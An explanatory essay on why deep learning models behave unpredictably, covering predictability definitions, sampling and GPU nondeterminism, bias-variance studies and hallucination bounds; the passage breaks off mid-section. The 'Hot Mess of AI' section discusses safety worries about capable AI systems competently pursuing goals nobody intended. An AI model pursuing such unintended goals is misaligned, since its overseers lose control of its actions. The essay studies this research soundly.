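# Is unpredictable behaviour in deep learning inevitable, or only unexplained?

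## What makes a model unpredictable, and to whom

Deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks. These are large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusts on examples, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. They label photographs, steer cars and write chatbots' replies, but they also surprise the people who build them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce a scathing film review that a text classifier had correctly marked as negative. Changing a single "this" to "that" made the classifier mark the review as positive.

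Researchers disagree about why such surprises happen. Some think the learning method makes them inevitable, because a system that learns statistically from a finite set of examples will always do things its makers did not foresee, however long anyone studies it. Others attribute most of them to ignorance, which a better theory or a closer look inside the network could reduce. But "unpredictable" has several meanings, and a network can be unpredictable in one sense but not in the others.

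### From training data to an output

A neural network is a function, f(x; θ). The input x might be an image or a piece of text, and θ stands for the weights, a list of numbers that runs to millions or even trillions of entries. Developers begin with random weights and then train the network. They choose a loss, L(θ), which measures how badly the network does on the training data, and apply the same small correction over and over:

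θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient from the weights, which moves them in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and a computer generates both from one number, the random seed. The same training procedure run with a different seed ends in different weights.

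A low training loss shows only that the network fits the examples it was trained on. Developers want a low expected loss over everything it will encounter, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the risk. The average training loss only estimates the risk, so the network with the lowest training loss will normally not be the one with the lowest risk. Developers therefore hold back some examples and measure errors on those. Such a test might show that a classifier errs on 8% of images, but not whether it will err on the next one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient, who cares much more about how reliable a diagnostic test is in her own case than about how reliable it is on average.

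Language models add a random step. For a given text, the network returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A separate routine draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. "The output" may mean the probabilities, which the weights and the prompt determine, or the generated text, which also depends on the random draws.

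A model's probabilities can be checked for calibration, which means that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability should turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is measured over many predictions, so it doesn't show whether a forecast is useful for a single case. For example, a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict any single toss.

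### Three choices behind the word

The most careful definition of predictability in this area comes from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers at Valencia, Cambridge and several other institutions. It starts from a plain observation: some things look unpredictable until somebody finds the pattern. Predictability must then depend on who is doing the predicting. Call whoever or whatever makes the forecast the predictor; it can be a person, the model itself or another program. Fix a family of predictors F_b that all work within a budget b of computing, memory, time or data. Each one sees a history H (the system, its inputs, earlier results) and states probabilities for an outcome V. A scoring rule S then penalises the distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome v that in fact occurs. The unpredictability Q is the lowest average penalty that any member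 of the family achieves:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂(V | H), v) ]

A common penalty is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the stated probability of "yes" and the result, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the best predictor correctly predicts every outcome with certainty, Q is zero.

Anyone who uses this formula has to choose what to forecast: one answer, an error rate over thousands of answers, or a type of behaviour, such as whether a chatbot will ever insult a customer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* focuses on whether the result will be correct or safe rather than on its wording, since people often use these systems to get text they could not have written themselves. Outputs can be predictable when their correctness is not, and vice versa. A classifier that gives every image the same label has perfectly predictable outputs,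 but predicting when it will be wrong requires solving the whole classification problem. A model that always fails is useless, yet anyone can predict that its next answer will be wrong, though not necessarily which wrong answer it will give.

What the predictor knows matters as much. A user has the prompt and some experience with the model. An outside tester may have a large record of past answers, while the developer also has the training data and the weights. A content filter has even more information in one respect, because it inspects the answer after the model has produced it.

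The last factor is how much computing power the predictor has. A predictor with the weights, the code, the seed and as much computing power as the model uses can run a copy and see the output, but this is a forecast only in a weak sense. It is harder and more useful to predict the result with less computing power than the model uses, or before anyone has trained the model.

The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems. Each succeeds on 62.5% of its journeys, so a held-out test that reported only the success rate would rank them equally. System A's failures vary with the bends in the road and system B's with the fog, so a simple formula with one variable predicts either of them well. Predicting the failures of C and D requires both variables. For E and F, no simple formula using bends and fog predicts failures well, and a more complex pattern may or may not exist.

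*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2022) in which a small statistical model forecast whether versions of the language model GPT-3 would succeed at tidying up data. It used only features of the task and of the GPT-3 version, without running GPT-3. The largest version was right about 69% of the time. For that version, the small model's Brier score was 0.125 (lower is better), while a forecaster who knew only the 69% would have scored about 0.21. GPT-3's own confidence did somewhat better, at 0.096, but getting it requires running GPT-3. By refusing the tasks to which the small model gave less than a 1% chance of success, users would have avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The models are old and the task is narrow, so we can infer little about present systems from these figures. But the experiment does show that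 someone who knows only a model's error rate may foresee far less than is possible.

Zhou and colleagues later found that language models tend to go wrong on questions that people rate as difficult, but that people make poor use of difficulty when they try to spot the errors.

The simplest example that separates the cases is a language model that gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half each when asked to toss a coin. A predictor who has the prompt and the weights, but not the seed for the draw, can do no better than forecast 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on every answer. Further study of the network will not lower that score, because the predictor already knows the exact probabilities. But the same predictor can forecast between 4,900 and 5,100 heads in 10,000 independent answers and be right about 95% of the time. With the seed and the ability to repeat the draw, the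 predictor could also predict each answer with certainty.

Another model could answer "heads" when the prompt has an even number of letters and "tails" when the number is odd. A tester who has a long record of prompts and answers but has not noticed the rule sees heads half the time, forecasts 50% and scores 0.25 again. A tester who notices the rule in the same record scores zero, with almost no computing.

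The coin-tossing model shows *irreducible unpredictability*, which is uncertainty that no predictor with the stated information and budget could remove. The letter-counting model shows *unexplained unpredictability*, which a better explanation would remove with the same information and budget. In the formula, Q is the irreducible part, and the unexplained part is the gap between Q and the score of the best predictor built so far. Any predictor's score is an upper bound on Q, but nobody can search the whole family F_b, so failing to find a better predictor does not establish a lower bound.

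### Explaining a rate and explaining a case

Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century over what would count as a better explanation, including whether a statistical law can explain a single event.

Carl Hempel, whose account of scientific explanation set the terms of the debate, held that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the two kinds of statistical explanation he recognised. A deductive-statistical explanation derives a narrower statistical regularity from a more general statistical law. An inductive-statistical explanation accounts for an individual case, such as John Jones recovering from his streptococcus infection because he took penicillin and almost everyone who takes penicillin recovers. On Hempel's account, an inductive-statistical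 explanation works only if the event was highly probable.

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with a counterexample. Suppose someone explains why Jones's cold cleared up within a week by saying that he took vitamin C and that almost all colds clear up within a week of taking it. The argument has exactly Hempel's form but explains nothing, because colds clear up within a week anyway. Salmon concluded that explanation depends on whether a factor changes the probability of the outcome. His statistical relevance model divides a population by every factor that makes a difference to the outcome, until no further division changes the odds within any group. One then explains a case by naming the homogeneous group it belongs to and giving the odds there. Salmon accepted the awkward consequence that the same facts explain why one patient recovers and why another in the same group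 does not. The encyclopedia entry raises the more radical possibility that quantum mechanics explains the rate at which atoms decay but not why a particular atom decays when it does.

For neural networks, the modest reading is safer. A *statistical explanation* accounts for why an outcome occurs at a certain rate, but not necessarily for which cases it occurs in. "System B fails more often in fog" is a good explanation of this kind, though it doesn't identify which foggy journey will end in failure. Salmon's idea of homogeneity is also useful in the dispute about inevitability. Calling the remaining failures irreducible means claiming that the foggy journeys form a homogeneous group for any predictor with the given information and budget. That claim is false if the failures turn out to cluster on wet roads and the predictor already had the road conditions.

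Salmon later gave up trying to capture explanation in purely statistical terms and turned to the causal processes that lead to an event. A related tradition explains by mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports broad agreement that a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. A *mechanistic explanation* of a network's behaviour would identify the internal parts that produce it. For the letter-counting model, that means finding the units that keep track of odd and even and showing how they lead to the answer. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

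Prediction does not always require explanation or follow from it. The small model that forecast GPT-3's failures contained no account of how GPT-3 works. A complete mechanistic account of the coin-tossing model would trace every step by which the network arrives at one half, but the chance of predicting each toss correctly would still be 50%. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) treats reproducibility, predictability and explainability as separate standards and finds that deep learning only partly meets each.

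### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from chance and *epistemic* when it comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the word's meaning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman are discussing a model's uncertainty about the world, but the same distinction applies to a predictor's uncertainty about the model itself.

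Hüllermeier and Waegeman question what "reducible" means in the usual description of aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible kind. In one of their diagrams, two classes of points overlap, and more data of the same sort would not separate them, but adding one more measurement for each point removes the overlap. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) remarks that even a die roll, the standard example of pure chance, can be seen as a purely physical process. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model may reveal structure in what another model treats as noise.

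Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this point with a very small example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit. The task is to predict the label in region 1, where it equals the bit. A million more examples from region 0 would leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, while a single example from region 1 would remove it. The uncertainty comes entirely from ignorance, yet more data of the usual kind will never reduce it. Young concludes that an uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of getting data. A very large test on familiar inputs may therefore give no information about behaviour that only an unfamiliar input brings out.

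The "random" numbers used in training or sampling normally come from a deterministic routine that starts from a seed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that if a system is deterministic and the family of predictors contains every computable function, unpredictability is zero, although finding the perfect predictor may be hopeless in practice. So a claim that a network's behaviour is inevitably unpredictable nearly always assumes some limit on the predictor's knowledge or resources, and the claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies that limit.

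### What each side claims

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known short case for inevitability in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, published in 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that "with statistical learning based systems, perfect accuracy is intrinsically hard to achieve". They distinguish capability from reliability. A travel agent program that books the right destination 90% of the time is capable of the task but would fail as a product, and the techniques that got it to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%.

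This claim uses the word "hard", which is weaker than "impossible", and the paper calls it an open question whether anyone can build deterministic systems out of stochastic components. The claim is also about accuracy rather than predictability. If the travel program failed on every journey with two stopovers and on no others, it could still be only 90% accurate, but anyone who knew the rule could foresee each failure. To conclude from inevitable errors that surprise is inevitable, one must also assume that the errors follow no pattern a predictor could find.

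Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, comes closer to supplying one. He argues that language models are inherently statistical because they depend so heavily on data and generate text probabilistically. Their size and complexity generally put purely mechanistic analysis out of reach, and he expects them to remain black boxes for the foreseeable future. He adds that many different designs and training methods work about equally well, so there is no single correct architecture from which to derive the behaviour. But if very different designs behave alike, they may share regularities that a theory could find.

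Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, take that line. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write, because researchers can record every weight, gradient and value inside the network and read the equation that drives training. They think the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, and they expect to find regularities beneath it. But their argument assumes full access, and Su points out that developers almost never disclose how they assembled their training data, even when they release the weights. The theory that Simon and colleagues have in mind also mostly concerns averages and other coarse quantities, so it could succeed completely and still not predict a particular answer.

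Both sides accept that the systems are extremely complex, but they disagree about how much simplicity lies underneath. Nguyen's position is somewhere between theirs. He agrees that mathematics and code specify a network completely, but he thinks the limits of prediction depend on how intelligible the network is, and he suggests that some of what networks compute may have no description short enough for a person to grasp. According to his survey, researchers can now often estimate the final loss of a large training run before paying for it, but they have no generally reliable way to tell in advance which inputs will count as unlike the training data.

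## Why the same prompt can give different answers

A chatbot asked the same question twice will usually give two different answers. Most of this variation is deliberate. The rest comes from the way computers add numbers, and engineers can remove it if they accept slower answers.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

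p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The exponentials make every probability positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature T is a positive number that the user or developer sets.

Suppose a model has to continue "Tomorrow it will be" and only three tokens are possible: "sunny" with a score of 2, "cloudy" with 1 and "wet" with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. At T = 0.5 the scores double, so the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99.

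| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| cloudy | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| wet | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Lowering the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order but moves probability towards the favourite.

The software chooses a token by dividing a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It then generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose segment contains that number. The number 0.7 gives "cloudy" at T = 1 and "sunny" at T = 0.5. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the same number with the same probabilities always selects the same token. Someone who controls the seed and everything else that enters the computation can therefore reproduce a sampled text exactly.

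Developers could avoid random sampling by always choosing the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. They often prefer to sample because greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text and because many users want more than one draft.

A single draw can change everything after it, because the model uses the chosen token to compute the next one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are nearly 10^94 possible 20-token continuations. The consequences are larger for an agent, a program that lets a language model call tools and act on the results. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that handles the same complaint by checking the account in one run and passing the customer to a human in another. Fixing the seed would not make every such agent repeatable, because a web page or database may have changed between runs.

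### Why temperature zero is not enough

The softmax formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software normally uses greedy decoding at that setting instead. In practice, the same prompt often still gives different text, even though greedy decoding involves no random numbers and should give the same result every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on "May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".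 Both birthplaces are correct. The 992 outputs that said "Queens, New York" later diverged from one another too.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that kept only three could store 1230 but would round 1234 to 1230. If it started with 1230 and added 4 three times, it would still have 1230. If it added the three 4s first, it would get 12, and 1230 + 12 = 1242, which it would store as 1240. The same four numbers give different sums depending on the order of addition. Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in a random order 10,000 times, and got 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

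Rounding alone does not explain why a computer would add the numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The usual explanation is parallel execution. Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that work at the same time. If each core adds its contribution to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation of this kind. On this view, the variation comes from the timing of the cores and looks close to physical chance.

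Thinking Machines found that this explanation is mostly wrong. Some GPU routines do behave this way, but a language model typically uses none of them when it generates text. When Horace He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, the results were identical to the last bit, even though the cores worked in parallel and rounded their results throughout.

Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, because this uses the chip more efficiently, and the size of the batch varies. When the batch is large, each core can work out a whole sum for one request. That would leave cores idle when the batch is small, so the software then splits each sum into pieces, gives them to several cores and adds up the partial results. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, so their rounding differs. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again,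 it would return exactly the same answers. But a user sees only her own request, and the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service.

Researchers at Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. With the new routines, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines. Improving one routine cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% more than the standard time. Thinking Machines had put little work into optimising the code, so these figures don't show how much slowdown repeatability requires.

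This case shows that uncertainty that is irreducible for a user may still be removable by the people who build the system. A user who knows only the prompt cannot predict which of the 80 texts she will get. Learning about batches does not help her, because she still doesn't know how busy the server is. An operator who records every batch could reproduce each answer. Once engineers understood the mechanism, they didn't need to predict the variation, because they could change the software to eliminate it.

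### Which tokens are at risk

Small rounding differences can have large effects. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They used bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Across the set-ups, its accuracy on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy figure looks worse than it is because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than 3 points. On MATH500, a larger test, the standard deviation was only about 1 point.

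The texts varied much more than the scores. On MATH500, over 90% of the problems led to different texts on at least some set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% did, but 32-bit numbers need twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept the share of diverging problems below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than using 32 bits throughout.

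Greedy decoding can give different answers on different set-ups when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Everything after that word could then be different, and a reasoning model's working is long enough for many such near-ties to occur.

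Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise in token probabilities directly. They ran four open-weight models on four types of GPU, 50 times in each configuration, and batched each test question with other randomly chosen questions. Token probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The noise in the scores before softmax was about the same for all tokens.

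Because of softmax, rounding errors change a token's probability most when it is near 0.5. With only two tokens, the probability of the first is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2))), where z_1 and z_2 are the tokens' scores. A small change in the gap between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If rounding moves the gap by 0.04, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.01, while a probability of 0.99 changes by only about 0.0004. Model size made little difference to the noise across four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

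Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run might be enough to estimate how exposed a text is to numerical noise, since its probabilities show where two tokens were almost equally likely, but they did not test this. If the idea works, one could predict where a text is likely to diverge between runs, but not which way it will go. The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more noise in larger batches, comparing sizes from 2 to 16 on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, comparing 8 to 32 on two or four GPUs. The set-ups differ too much to tell which result is more typical.

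### Consistent and scattered errors

Repeated answers to one question also show what kind of error a model makes. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 12 every time. Another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first is always off in the same direction, while the second is right on average and scatters around the truth. Statisticians separate the two with the bias-variance decomposition. For an answer f that varies between samples and a correct answer y,

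E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − y)² + E[(f − E[f])²]

where E stands for the average over samples. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the consistent part of the error. The second is the variance, the part that changes from one sample to the next. The first model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 0, and the second has the reverse. Someone who has seen a few answers from the first model can forecast its next mistake exactly. For the second, even a long record only gives the odds, so repeated sampling measures a noise floor for any predictor without the seed.

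*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to AI safety. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that competently pursue a goal nobody intended, which would show up as bias. Hägele and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, asked whether capable models might instead fail as a "hot mess", with actions that serve no consistent goal, which would show up as variance. In classical statistics the variance comes from retraining the model, for instance with a new seed, but they kept each model fixed and varied the random draws and, in some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. They defined *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error, each summed over all questions in a set. It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

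The researchers tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open-weight Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and automated tests check the result. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

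Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Part of this could be due to difficulty, since models reason longer on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. When several answers to the same question were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change, as theory predicts. Hägele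 and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### The re-measurement

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) challenges the results on model size, objecting to how the metric treats a model that is usually right.

In the multiple-choice tests behind those results, each answer is a single letter. The calculation gives that letter a probability of almost 1 and every other letter about 10^−12, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. It then finds the model's central answer with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n probabilities for each letter and takes the nth root. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model answers A eight times out of nine and B once. The geometric mean is about 0.05 for A and about 2 × 10^−11 for B. After rescaling, the central answer is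 A with near certainty, so the bias is practically zero and the calculation counts the whole error as variance.

Graham and colleagues ran made-up answers through the original code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000 for incoherence, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that spread its answers evenly over three options scored 0.940, which is less incoherent than the model that was nearly always right.

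They show that for one-letter answers, error-incoherence over a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, two models might each answer ten questions ten times. On five questions, the small model gives the same wrong answer every time, and on the other five it is right eight times out of ten. It therefore has 60 wrong answers and 10 departures from its most common answers, a score of 0.17. The large model is always right on five questions and right nine times out of ten on the others, so it has 5 wrong answers and 5 departures, a score of 1. The large model departs from its most common answers half as often as the small model, but its score is six times as high.

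Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to three families of open-weight models, using the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. The measures included how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, and the same happened on the science questions.

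The objection is right about how people are likely to read the metric, but it doesn't show that the metric is miscalculated. Hägele and colleagues defined it as a share of the error, and they noted that a model can make fewer errors while a larger share of them is inconsistent. The geometric mean explains little of the contrast between the two models, since with ordinary squared error the model that is right eight times out of nine would score 0.89 and the consistently wrong one 0.11. A mostly correct model will score as incoherent on any measure that divides by the total error if its few mistakes are scattered. The multiple-choice results therefore support only the narrow claim that the errors larger models still make on hard questions are often less consistent, not that larger models behave more erratically. On Graham and colleagues' measures, larger models behave less erratically.

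The finding about longer reasoning is more secure. Graham and colleagues did not re-test it, and their objection doesn't easily explain it. Low accuracy tends to lower the score, but the questions with the longest reasoning had lower accuracy and higher scores. In the comparison within single questions, accuracy was about equal, so for one-letter answers a higher score must mean that more answers differed from the usual one. The coding and imitation results, which rest on squared error, have not been re-tested either.

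The prediction about industrial accidents requires much more extrapolation. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a clear target and believe that the training objectives matched it reasonably well. They worry that bias would dominate where developers specify the objective badly, which is the situation that people who fear misaligned goals have in mind.

Graham and colleagues mention two causes of real variation in answers besides noise in the model. A question may allow several readings, or the model may have no settled preference and still have to pick something. In one study they cite, researchers forced a model to choose between saving people of different nationalities, and it chose each nation with a certain probability. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it every time. To limit both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or a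 clearly desirable answer. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times and had another language model group compatible answers. On average, the models held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The questions were chosen to make contradictions hard to excuse, so this low figure does not show that the models are consistent elsewhere, but it does suggest that some of the inconsistency in other tests comes from the questions.

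A model's behaviour can be repeatable or predictable without being both. With He's routines, the Feynman prompt gives the same text in all 1,000 runs, but nobody could have written that text down before the first run. Similarly, the film-review classifier that changed its verdict when "this" became "that" would presumably make the same mistake every time someone submitted the altered review, but its developers had not foreseen it. The coin-tossing model's answers vary, but how often each one appears is easy to forecast.

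## Why a model fitted to data must make some errors

Engineers can make a language model give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, but then it repeats its false answers too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible but false statements *hallucinations*.

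Nobody can work out a person's birthday from a rule, so a model whose training data didn't include it can only guess or decline to answer. The best mathematical argument for inevitable errors is based on such facts, and derives a minimum error rate from an estimate of how much the training data left out.

### Estimating what the data left out

Suppose the training data contain ten sentences that each state somebody's birthday. Four give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's and two give Mozart's. Two private people, Rosa Lindqvist and Tom Okafor, appear once each. How likely is the next such sentence to be about someone none of the ten mentions?

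In 1953, I. J. Good published the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. It is the number of sentences whose subject appears exactly once, divided by the total number of sentences. Here that is 2/10, or 20%.

To see why this works, we can take each sentence off the list in turn and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for every sentence except the two about Lindqvist and Okafor. Two of the ten sentences would therefore have introduced someone new to a reader of the other nine, so 20% is a reasonable guess for the chance that an eleventh sentence will mention someone new.

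The estimate is a share of sentences rather than people. Two of the five people on the list (40%) appear only once, but the famous ones will also take up more of the future sentences. Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples whose subject appears exactly once the *singleton rate*.

Statisticians call the quantity that Good and Turing wanted to estimate the missing mass: the true probability that the next example is one the data do not contain. For N independent examples, the estimate lies within

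1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the missing mass with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For a million examples and γ = 0.01, that is about 0.6 percentage points. For ten examples the formula gives a margin of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee needs no knowledge of how many people there are or how famous each of them is.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. They assumed conditions that favour the model. Every training document states at most one fact, all the facts are true, and all the documents come independently from one unchanging source. The facts are arbitrary, like who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday, so that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement likelier than another. Then, with a probability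 of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n

MF is the share of facts that appear exactly once ("monofacts", another name for singletons), F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible hallucinations and n is the number of documents. The last two terms of the formula are tiny when n is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

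Miscalibration is the important term. To measure it, one groups the statements to which the model gives the same probability, then compares the total probability the model gives each group with the group's share of the source text. Miscalibration is zero if the two match for every group.

In the birthday list, unseen facts make up about 20% of what the source will produce next, so a calibrated model must give unseen statements at least roughly that much probability. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false than true, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods, which gives the bound.

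### Using a generator as a judge

This bound covers only arbitrary facts and a model that generates text without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues generalised it by relating generating valid text to classifying text as valid or invalid. Any model that generates text also assigns a probability to each text, so one can use those probabilities to classify texts. A model that classifies texts poorly in this way must also generate invalid ones.

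Let V be the valid statements and E the errors in a finite set of plausible statements. The training text follows a distribution p that contains only valid statements. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict a large body of text and produces a *base model* with a distribution p̂. The base model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

The judging test works as follows. Toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a valid statement from p, and on tails, pick one of the errors at random, each with the same chance. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let err_iiv be the judge's rate of mistakes ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Then

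err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single point: it is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the accepted statements together and the share of the training text that they make up.

The proof deals with accepted and rejected statements separately.

- Among accepted statements, the judge's mistakes are errors that it let through. Each has a chance of 1/(2|E|) of coming up in the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
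- Among rejected statements, the judge's mistakes are valid statements. If they make up a share r of the training text, they come up in the test with a probability of r/2, so twice the judge's mistakes is r. The model gives all rejected statements together at least r − δ. No more than |V| of them are valid, and each of those has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements can account for |V|/|E| at most. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

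Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

For example, an unknown birthday has one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is wrong whenever the coin lands heads, so err_iiv is one half. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

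For a whole training set of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. This is the basis of their best-known example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The word "about" covers some large corrections. The second term takes off only half a percentage point for birthdays, but the third takes off 12 points with a million training examples and 1.5 points with 100 million.

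The theorem allows a model to get every singleton right and make all its errors about people who never appeared in the data. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learner that does this by memorising every birthday it has seen, including Lindqvist's and Okafor's, and picking random dates for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum. The singletons are used only to estimate how often questions about people who never appeared will come up.

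### Facts with and without a pattern

The singleton bound depends on three premises: the facts follow no pattern, the model is calibrated, and it answers instead of abstaining.

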